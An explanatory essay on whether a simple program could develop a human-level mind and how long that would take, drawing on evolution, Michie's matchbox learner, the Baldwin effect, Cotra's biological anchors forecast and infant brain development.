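# Whether an AI could develop its own mind, and how long that would take

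## What it would mean for a machine to develop its own mind

For about as long as the field of artificial intelligence (AI) has existed, people have speculated that a machine could develop a mature mind from a modest start, without engineers designing it. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that programmers imitate a child's mind and then educate it, and the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, listed "self-improvement" among the seven topics to study, as Hall recounts in *Self-improving AI* (2007).

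Suppose someone writes a fairly simple program, starts it on a computer and leaves it alone. Could the program develop into a mature mind? If so, would that take a weekend, twenty years, or longer than the person's lifetime?

"Mature mind" is a loose term. In *AI-GAs*, a paper on algorithms that might generate AI, Clune (2019) uses "general AI" for systems roughly as smart as humans or smarter, and declines to define it further. A rough standard is enough to judge most attempts. The machine should have the breadth of an adult's abilities, including the ability to learn a new trade. Whether it would feel anything is a separate question.

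The two natural precedents for developing a mind took very different amounts of time. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain, while a child born with that brain takes about twenty years to grow up.

### Evolution, childhood and self-redesign

The word "develop" covers three processes, and arguments about machine minds often slide from one to another without notice.

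Evolution changes a population over generations, as the traits of individuals that leave more offspring spread. Childhood changes one individual through experience, without changing their genes. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) compares the two processes over a single generation of animals. The animals perform many billions of steps of learning during their lives, while differences in reproduction shift the population's balance of traits only slightly. The learning is lost when the animals die, although humans preserve some of theirs through teaching and writing. Pope therefore considers the evolution of human abilities a bad analogy for the training of AI.

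The essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes the same relation as one between an outer and an inner algorithm. When researchers train a program to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm picks moves based on the screen, and the outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better. In the history of the brain, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain's own workings were the inner one. But the brain also learns, which adds a layer to the human case. A researcher who trains a machine might therefore be repeating the work of evolution or only that of a childhood, and the expected time depends heavily on which. Roboticists call the machine counterpart of childhood autonomous mental development. In this process, a system acquires mental skills through its own activity in a world, starting from a fixed program that is not specific to any task.

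In recursive self-improvement, a system redesigns itself or builds its successor, and the better version then does the next redesign. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that the statistician Irving John Good described such a process in 1965 and expected it to end in an "intelligence explosion". A child has no comparable power over the rules by which its brain learns. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that some companies apply the term to any contribution AI makes to improving a model, while others require that AI do the whole job on its own. The process is already under way by the looser definition, since Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision.

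Hall adds that a mind able to build its own equal is not necessarily able to improve without limit. A machine could grow to the level of a human adult and stop there, and the person who left it running would still come back to a mature mind.

The broader term "bootstrapping" applies to any system that uses its existing abilities to gain greater ones, with little or no further design from outside.

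### What has to come from outside

"Without human design" comes in degrees, because a learner needs several things before it can learn at all:

- Hardware, meaning the physical machine, or a body and brain.
- An architecture, the layout of the system's parts and the connections between them.
- A learning rule, the procedure that changes the system in response to experience. It is distinct from anything the system has learned.
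- A goal or an evaluator. An evaluator is whatever decides that one behaviour or version is better than another, such as the rules of a game, a test suite, a teacher or survival.
- An environment to act in, or data to learn from.

People can specify all of these in detail or leave some of them to an automatic search. Clune's paper compares these two approaches. In what he calls the manual approach, researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as kinds of memory, attention and curiosity, and someone then has to combine dozens or hundreds of them. In the alternative, an AI-generating algorithm "bootstraps itself up from scratch" and finds the building blocks itself. To do so, it would have to produce its own architectures, learning rules and learning environments.

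Clune argues partly from the history of computer vision. Programmers first tried to write the whole system by hand, with poor results. Then they designed detectors for edges and textures and let a program learn how to combine them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to let the program learn everything from the images, and it did better. Clune also argues that evolution has already produced the human mind this way, though with "unfathomable amounts of computation". He allows that people may have to provide some raw materials, such as the types of artificial neuron. He considers the automatic creation of environments the hardest and least studied part of the programme, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of programs that learn how to learn, still calls research on it very sparse.

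Automating one part of a learning system tends to create another part, one level up, for people to design. A program that searches for good learning rules needs a search procedure and a way to tell good rules from bad ones, and somebody writes both. The evaluation method is the easiest part to overlook. When Scientific American looked at AI systems that write and refine software, people were still largely responsible for evaluation. They set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress.

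### A machine that learned noughts and crosses

Even when nobody designs a machine's strategy, people can still design much of the rest. In 1961, for example, the British researcher Donald Michie had no computer to hand, so he built a learning machine out of matchboxes. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) explains how it learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe).

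The machine always moved first. It had 287 boxes, one for each position that the first player could face, with rotations and mirror images of a position sharing a box. Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a square on which the machine could play. To get a move, the operator shook and tilted the box for the current position, and the first bead to roll to the front decided the move. After a defeat, the operator removed the bead played from each box used in the game. After a draw, the operator added one extra bead of the colour played to each of those boxes, and after a win, three.

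The box for the empty board started with twelve beads, four each for a corner, a side and the centre, so each opening had a one in three chance. If the game opened in the centre, a win raised the chance of choosing the centre again to 7 in 15, about 47%, while a defeat lowered it to 3 in 11, about 27%. Boxes for the last stage of a game started with only one bead of each colour, so a single defeat removed the losing move. Michie gave the later boxes fewer beads because the last moves usually affect the result most.

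He later had a program written that did much the same on a Pegasus 2 computer, playing about a game a second. When both sides learned as they played each other, they came close to expert play within minutes, after a few hundred games. Researchers now call this self-play, which means training a system against versions of itself or on exercises they produce.

Nobody told either version which moves were good, but Michie had listed the positions, merged the symmetrical ones, excluded illegal moves and set the reward for a win. He also had to correct the learning rule, because the program never settled into faultless play against an opponent that moved at random. Michie suspected that the rewards and punishments were too strong and had fixed bad habits early. The next version judged each result against the average of past results, a change the program had no means of making itself.

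No amount of play would have produced a 288th box. Hall calls the general problem inductive bias, the built-in leaning that every learner needs to draw conclusions from limited experience. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower, and 287 labelled boxes are a very strong bias. By Hall's account, half a century of attempts at broader learning had met the same problem: programs that learned from experience could not leave a predefined area, and programs with wider scope "learned" because people programmed them. Critics called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

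Hall thinks the critics generalised too far. He argues that science has no visible upper limit on what it can learn, so a group of human-level machines doing science together should have none either. This is a decent argument about what happens after machines reach human level, but it is much less helpful in explaining how a simple program would get there.

### Neural networks, language models and the FLOP

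A box for every position works only in tiny games. Backgammon has roughly 10<sup>20</sup> positions, and a learner will never see most of them, so it needs a way to apply what it learns from one position to similar ones. Most current systems do this with a neural network, a large mathematical function that loosely imitates connected brain cells. Numbers enter at one side, and each node combines the numbers it receives and passes a result to the next layer. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine how much influence each number has.

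Training adjusts a network's weights. The network produces an output, a training program measures the error, and the learning rule changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this over a great many examples leaves useful patterns in the network that nobody wrote down. In an image network, early layers may come to detect edges and later ones faces (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

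A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. In the first and most expensive stage of training, it predicts what comes next in passages written mostly by people, and its weights are corrected. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and those that lead to reward become more likely. Michie's beads are an early example. For a language model, the reward may come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check that a calculation is right or a program works. Finally, developers connect the model to agent code, an ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and a way of working through long tasks.

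| What the learner needs | Michie's matchboxes | A large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Boxes, beads and an operator | Data centres full of chips |
| Architecture | One box for each of 287 positions | A layered network that people designed |
| Learning rule | Add or remove beads | Adjust weights to reduce error or raise reward |
| Evaluator | Win, draw or defeat | Match with the actual text, then human ratings or automatic checks |
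| Environment or data | Games against an opponent | Text from a great many human authors, then exercises |

The language model develops far more for itself than the matchboxes did, but people had already worked out much of what it learns from text.

Researchers measure the work of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025, a figure that Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays. That many operations would take about 3,200 years on one chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> a second, or about twelve days on 100,000 such chips running constantly.

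### Four clocks

The twelve days and the 3,200 years describe the same amount of work, so the answer to "how long did it take?" depends on which clock is used.

Evolution proceeds in generations, but their number alone is a poor measure of duration, since a human generation lasts decades, a bacterial one can last under an hour, and a simulated one may be over in a second. Wall-clock time is the time that passes for an observer from the start of development to the finished ability. Experience time is how much living, play or reading the learner does. Computation is the total arithmetic performed, measured in FLOP.

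If 1,000 copies of a program run for one day, each in its own copy of a simulated world, together they accumulate 1,000 days of experience, or about two years and nine months. An observer waits only one day, but the computer does 1,000 times the work of running one copy for that day. A generation passes only if somebody then selects the best copies and makes altered versions of them.

Twenty years contain about 7,300 days, so 7,300 copies of an AI could together collect a childhood's worth of days in a single day. However, every copy would be living its first day, with no earlier days to build on. Developers can pool what the copies learned and start the next day from there, but a lesson that depends on the previous day's lesson still has to come after it.

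A faster machine avoids this problem because its experiences still come one after another. Hall imagines a human-level AI running at 1,000 times human speed, which would read a book in a second, finish a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. At that speed, a twenty-year childhood would last a little over seven days. This assumes that the machine's surroundings speed up too, which is possible in a simulation but not with a human teacher or a falling ball. Hall also warns against confusing speed with the capacity to learn. If a machine can learn nothing more complex than noughts and crosses, running it 1,000 times faster would get it to that limit sooner without raising the limit.

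Real projects often report only some measures of how long training took. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five, a system trained to play the video game Dota 2, beat the world champions after ten months of training that used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the total was roughly 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. That is well under a thousandth of the computation used in the largest training runs of 2025, which a reader couldn't infer from the ten months alone.

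### Four questions for every case

Evolution, children, robots, game players and self-editing programs differ so much that a bare comparison of their times would mean very little. Four questions put them on a common footing:

1. What did people, or nature, supply?
2. What did the system develop for itself?
3. How long did that take, and by which clock?
4. Where did it stop?

The answers depend on one another. A short time is less impressive if the designers supplied most of the ability, and a machine may stop improving early because of its hardware, its evaluator or an environment in which it has nothing left to learn. More time would help with only some of these limits. Michie's machine, for example, could not have learned a second game however long it played noughts and crosses.

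## How evolution produced the human brain, and what repeating it would cost

Evolution is the only process known to have produced a human-level mind from a simple start. It had no designer, and the only test was whether an animal survived and left offspring. It was also extremely slow, so anyone hoping to repeat it on a computer has to work out how much of it needs repeating.

### Six hundred million years

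The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the first nervous systems probably appeared only about 600 million years ago. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes it as a tiny worm-like animal with very primitive nerves. The human line split from the crow line about 300 million years ago, from the elephant line about 100 million years ago, and from the chimpanzee line about six million years ago.

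Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. About three million years ago, a typical hominin had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres, not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. A modern human brain is about 1,350 cubic centimetres, three times as large. At 25 years per generation, that growth took about 120,000 generations. Each generation added less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre on average, although the growth was uneven.

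A computer that simulated one generation a second would finish 120,000 generations in about 33 hours. But each generation was a population of hominins who grew up, learned and competed, and a simulation would have to include enough of this to distinguish better brains from worse ones. Hominins also started with brains capable of vision, movement, memory and learning. Those abilities had evolved over nearly 600 million years, mostly in animals that bred much faster than humans do.

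Selection changed the genes that affect how many neurons a brain has, how large its regions are, how connections strengthen or weaken with use, what feels pleasant or painful, and how long childhood lasts. The genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections individually. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, while an adult brain has at least 100 trillion connections. Storing a single bit for each connection would take more than 10,000 times the genome's capacity.

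Genes contain something like instructions for growing a brain that can learn. Evolution supplied the hardware, the architecture, the learning rule, and pleasure and pain as an inner evaluator. Each child still has to learn a language, the local customs and how to use tools.

### How learning can speed up evolution

Learning can affect evolution even though children do not inherit what their parents learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that animals able to learn a useful skill would leave more offspring, and that over many generations the skill could become inborn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

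Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested the idea with a simple simulation. Each simulated animal has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if all 20 are right, so 19 correct connections are worth no more than none. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and a wrong one gives no hint about which one is right.

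One gene controls each connection and comes in three forms. A 1 sets the connection correctly from birth, a 0 sets it incorrectly, and a ? leaves a switch that the animal can set for itself. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the details. The population has 1,000 animals. In the first generation, each gene has a 25% chance of being a 1, a 25% chance of being a 0 and a 50% chance of being a ?. Each animal then gets up to 1,000 random guesses at the settings of its switches. An animal that finds the right combination after *i* guesses has a fitness of

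*F* = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − *i*) / 1,000

An animal born with all 20 connections correct has a fitness of 20. One that needs 400 guesses has a fitness of 12.4, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. The program chooses parents in proportion to fitness and mixes their genes to make the next generation. Offspring do not inherit the switch settings their parents found.

Without learning, every gene would be a 1 or a 0. Fifty generations of 1,000 animals would give 50,000 attempts at a problem with more than a million possible answers. If each attempt were an independent random draw, the chance of at least one success would be just under 5%. Selection couldn't improve these odds before the first success, because all animals with wrong answers would be equally fit.

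Learning makes a partly correct set of genes useful, and each additional correct gene makes it more useful, so selection can favor animals that are closer to the right set. An animal with ten 1s and ten ?s has only 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, switch settings to try, and 1,000 random guesses will find the right one about 62% of the time. With eleven 1s and nine ?s, the chance rises to about 86%. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close. Only about three of the first 1,000 animals carry no 0s and so can succeed, but they are enough for selection to start.

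Within 50 generations, the 0s had almost disappeared, leaving about 55% 1s and 45% ?s. According to Turney, average fitness had reached about 11.6, compared with about 1 for a population that could not learn. The ?s lasted because an animal with only a few switches left to learn can set them in a few guesses, so selection does little to replace the last ?s with 1s. When Harvey ran the model for 500 generations, the share of ?s kept falling but never reached zero.

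The simulated animals also have to recognise the right combination when they find it. Hinton and Nowlan mention in a footnote that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can work. They built it into the model, so the simulation shows how learning can speed up evolution in animals that reliably recognise success, but not how that ability arises.

Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, found that evolution could solve the problem without learning. They ran Hinton and Nowlan's model with equal numbers of 1s and 0s and no learning, and the correct genotype took over the population in 14 of 100 runs, each time in fewer than 150 generations. Hinton and Nowlan had reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning, and for years other researchers took this to mean that it could not.

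An animal with all 20 genes correct has 20 times the fitness of the others, and about one in 19 of its matings with random partners produces another fully correct animal. By that count, it leaves slightly more than one fully correct descendant on average. That is enough for the combination to spread, contrary to the earlier argument that mating would break it up too quickly.

| Simulation with 20 genes | Animals | Guesses per lifetime | Result |
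|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Nowlan | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 | Almost no 0s after 50 generations, but many ?s remain |
| Santos and colleagues | 1,000 | None | Correct genotype takes over in about 17% of runs, after 174 generations on average |
| Santos and colleagues | 100,000 | None | Correct genotype almost always takes over, after 28 generations on average |

A population of 100,000 animals that can't learn does about as well as 1,000 that can. The learners together test up to a million combinations per generation, so they succeed in few generations because they search much more in each. Learning therefore makes evolution look faster when speed is measured in generations than when it is measured in trials.

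This is still an advantage, because a guess takes far less time and energy than growing another animal. It should matter most in species with small populations and slow reproduction, such as hominins. But Santos and colleagues also point out that nobody had found clear evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature, and that the simulation depends on carefully chosen numbers. With 30 genes and the same 1,000 guesses, even a very large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

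Too much learning can slow the evolution of instincts. Good learners can get by without good instincts, so selection for those instincts is weak. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolved networks to recognise patterns and found that the genes improved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning. In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017), a population of 1,000 animals with 1,000 guesses each made the whole solution inborn in roughly 17% of cases, and those cases took an average of 2,026 generations.

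Turney concludes from this that a machine learning system that can change its own bias should probably start with a weak one, which leaves a lot to learning, and move gradually towards a strong one. Michie's matchboxes, with their 287 fixed positions, started with a strong bias instead.

### If evolution could do it, can engineers?

Many people have taken the evolution of intelligence as evidence that engineers can build it. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec made the comparison with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

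Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success shows only that the problem is not extremely hard, and engineers solve it in their own way. This version needs a separate reason to believe that engineers can do so, because the history of life provides none. In the second, engineers run an evolutionary process on very fast computers. Both versions assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve.

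That assumption is difficult to check by looking at the Earth. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> of them, everyone who looks into the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Because of it, our own existence may provide very little evidence about the odds.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know these rules, and you find you are in one of the first ten rooms.

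Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. Everyone is in a low-numbered room after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails, so finding yourself in one makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours the outcome with more people, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at the room number. The two effects cancel out, so the odds are even.

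Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption very strongly supports the engineers' argument. If intelligence evolves easily, vastly more planets have observers like us, so easy evolution starts out 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely as the very lucky kind. Shulman and Bostrom are uneasy about settling a question in biology almost without evidence. Under the same assumption, anyone who gives some chance to the world containing infinitely many observers like them would become certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also consider the evidence under the self-sampling assumption alone.

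Some of that evidence comes from other clever animals, because the selection effect guarantees only that one line of descent leads to observers. Octopuses have large nervous systems and good memories, and they sometimes use tools. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants use tools and pass the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection. These animals share a worm-like ancestor but evolved their abilities separately, so developing them from a primitive nervous system can't have been a freak event.

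The evidence doesn't show how likely the first and last steps were. All these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once, so that step may have been the improbable one. No second species has reached human-level intelligence. Humans may have prevented it by taking over the role of dominant tool-user, or the last step may be very hard. An octopus brain may also work in a way that would not produce a human mind even if the brain were much larger, just as a chess program does not become a general thinker when it runs on a bigger computer. In a set of slides, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from crow to human is hard, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

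The timing of evolution provides another clue, first explored by the physicist Brandon Carter. The economist Robin Hanson explains the idea with a row of locks. Someone has one hour to open them all by trial and error, though some would normally take far longer. You hear only about people who succeed. For them, the hard locks all take about the same time on average, however hard they are, because anyone who spent ten hours on one is excluded. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as one hard lock took. If a lot of the hour remains, there probably weren't many hard locks.

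Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Earth may stay habitable for about 1.1 billion more, so roughly 80% of the available time had passed. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power *n*. With seven hard steps, only about 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21%, of the planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it as early as the Earth did. With 100 steps, the figure would be around one in five billion. Shulman and Bostrom also infer from the model that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated, the period in which hominin brains tripled in size.

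This counts against the idea that the human brain needed a long series of lucky accidents, but it doesn't show that intelligence is common. Carter thought it was probably rare. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, it would probably have appeared much earlier in the Earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-sampling assumption gives the argument moderate support at most.

### The price of running evolution again

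Even if evolution on Earth needed no special luck, repeating it might take far too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons, roughly a tenth of them in insects. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year of computing would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron must be. The total would be about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP.

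Engineers repeating the process could avoid much of evolution's waste. Evolution also shaped immune systems and digestion, kept producing mutations that had always been fatal, and favored intelligence only when its benefits outweighed the extra food and slower growth it required. Shulman and Bostrom think avoiding this waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and see no good way to tell which.

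The best-known estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. According to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, had asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when developers could afford it.

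Nobody knew how much computation that was, so Cotra used biology to make a range of guesses. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* counts six of these "anchors". The evolution anchor is the computation that all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Three other anchors combine the processing power of a human brain with trends in how neural networks learn. The lifetime anchor counts only the computation that one person's brain performs while they grow up.

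The derivation of the evolution anchor is short. Nuño Sempere quotes it in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*:

| Factor | Cotra's estimate |
|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | About 600 million years, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds |
| Animals alive at any moment | About 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Computation by an average animal | About 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP a second |
| Total | 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>21</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP |

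The average animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. Cotra estimated that there are between 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> living nematodes, which together perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second. Seven billion humans, at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, perform slightly fewer, about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and for most of history there were few humans or none. The worms therefore account for most of the total.

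These factors are rough guesses, but the total is so large that small errors hardly matter. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 4, a language model released in 2025. The evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times as much. If the computation used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold every year, it would reach the anchor in about 20 years, since 5<sup>20</sup> is roughly 10<sup>14</sup>.

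Growth could not continue that long without enormous improvements in hardware. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would need about 32 trillion years to perform 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Finishing in one year would take about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> such chips. At a kilowatt each, they would use about 18,000 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

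Cotra never expected developers to train an AI this way. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% in her overall forecast, and many readers treated it as an upper limit on how long AI would take, since it assumes AI needs as much computation as evolution used. A lay summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, recommends her report, with some caveats, as the most informative forecast on the subject. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* notes that in a 2023 survey, her report was the second most common source that people relied on for their AI timelines.

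### Is 10<sup>41</sup> a ceiling?

Sempere objects that the estimate covers the neurons but not the world around them. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees, touches and eats, so a simulation has to calculate the surroundings too. The Go-playing program AlphaGo needed a simulated board as well as a neural network, but a Go board takes very little computation to simulate. Sempere could not say how detailed a world would have to be for intelligence to evolve in it. Something like the video game Minecraft, which an ordinary computer can run, might be enough, or it might take a physical simulation of the whole planet.

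One reader replied with a rough calculation that assumed the simulation uses 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a second on the environment, less than half of what it uses on brains. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, so every ten-metre square would get close to 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, about as much as a high-end graphics card provides. This would probably be enough for fairly detailed physics. Providing that much computation for each nematode would take around ten million times more, but the reader doubted that worms needed such a detailed environment.

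Sempere was not fully convinced, because animals and objects move between squares and the world has to stay consistent. Splitting the work among huge numbers of chips also causes delays when the chips exchange information, and the same reader accepted that these delays could stretch the run to decades even with enough hardware. Using robots in the real world would avoid simulating the physics, but Shulman and Bostrom think repeating the important developments might then take millions of years.

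The estimate could be too low or too high for other reasons. It leaves out the information processing done by cells outside the brain, such as those in the immune system. If evolution on Earth was unusually lucky, a rerun might also have to cover many planets' worth of failures. On the other hand, Cotra argues that nature's populations were probably much larger than an efficient search needs, and that survival is a very noisy test of intelligence. An engineer could test for the desired abilities directly.

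Ahuja and Schmidt tried to check the figure another way. They took the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun and converted it into computation at the efficiency of living things. This gave upper limits of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. The result supports that figure only weakly, because they describe their work as a draft that may not be fully fact-checked, and because a simple calculation gives a very different answer. A human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 20 watts. At that efficiency, all the sunlight since the first neurons would power around 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP.

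Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects the comparison with evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he argues that people will write the learning algorithm themselves instead of running a search to find it, as they already do when they design neural networks and learning rules. On this view, the program's source code corresponds to the genome, and a training run corresponds to a childhood. The relevant estimate of the computation required is then the lifetime anchor, which Cotra puts at about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, as Byrnes notes in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*.

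That is smaller than the evolution anchor by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>, so the estimate depends heavily on whether he is right. His argument is convincing as a description of how people currently build AI, but somebody still has to find the right code, which takes years of research that the FLOP figure doesn't include. The argument is also much less relevant to a machine that is supposed to develop a mind without human design. If nobody writes the inner algorithm, something has to search for it, as Clune's AI-generating algorithms would. Such a project could start from neural networks and learning rules that people have already invented, and skip a large but unknown part of evolution's work.

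Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, attacked the whole approach in 2021. He saw no reason to estimate how much computation an engineered mind would need from the amount used in biology. He also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then, invalidating the calculation. In 1900, for example, nobody could have built an aeroplane with any amount of material, but by 1920 people had learned how.

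### Why the forecast came out too late

Cotra's report estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with about the breadth of a human mind, would most likely arrive in the 2050s. By 2022, she had moved her own estimate to 2040. In February 2026, Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged that the original date was no longer plausible and tried to find the mistake. Because AGI had not yet arrived, he compared Cotra's forecast with newer forecasts and measured progress.

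Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of how fast "effective compute" would grow. Effective compute is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. If a better algorithm needs only half as much computation to reach the same result, effective compute doubles on the same chips. Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

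Cotra was roughly right about chip spending and prices. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was around 200%. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it increases about 600-fold in five years, while at 10.7-fold a year it increases about 140,000-fold. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's version of the model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

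Cotra had taken her figure mainly from a study of image recognition. In that study, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, because a narrow task with a clear score is easier to optimise than general intelligence. Alexander says later research suggested the opposite, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a task like AlexNet's, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room for improvement.

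Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part than on the other main parts of her model. A pseudonymous critic, Nostalgebraist, had also warned that the report looked complicated but depended on one or two poorly supported numbers. He was mainly concerned about Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation, and mentioned algorithms only briefly.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, but that the new kind of AI Yudkowsky predicted had not appeared. Progress had mostly come from bigger training runs and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had expected.

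Some of Alexander's critics disagreed, pointing to models that use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer, a method that became important around 2024. By their estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with at most about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. They argued that much of the recent progress therefore came from the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Others replied that extra thinking soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so it gave AI a large one-time boost without changing the long-term trend. Both sides accept that the method mattered, and differ mostly over how big a change must be to count as a new approach.

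The critics also objected to using evolution in the forecast at all. They argued that averaging several estimates helps only if each one has some connection to the answer, and that the computation done by nematodes over 600 million years has no obvious connection to how humans evolved, let alone to how people build AI. Alexander replies that including evolution made almost no difference, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. He says the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor he finds most plausible, which is based on a human brain working on tasks that last hours or days.

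## How long a human child takes to mature, and whether a machine would need as long

A machine that starts with a learning rule written by people skips most of what evolution had to do, so childhood is a closer precedent for it than evolution is. Childhood takes about twenty years, but some of the reasons involve food and growing bodies, which don't apply to a computer program. Whether a machine would need as long therefore depends on why children do.

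### What a newborn starts with

A foal can walk within hours of birth, while a child needs about a year. The usual explanation used to be that human babies are born too early, with unfinished brains, because their large heads have to fit through a pelvis that walking upright keeps narrow.

Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, dispute this. They rely on a comparison of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammal species, which places human birth fairly late in the sequence. By birth, the brain has formed most of its neurons and grown the long fibres that link them, and scans show that its main pathways already look much like an adult's. During the first year it forms huge numbers of synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another, and coats many of its fibres in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals.

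The senses also work early. Even in premature babies, touching different limbs activates different parts of the brain. Between two and nine months, some regions begin to respond specifically to faces, places or bodies, but control of movement comes much later.

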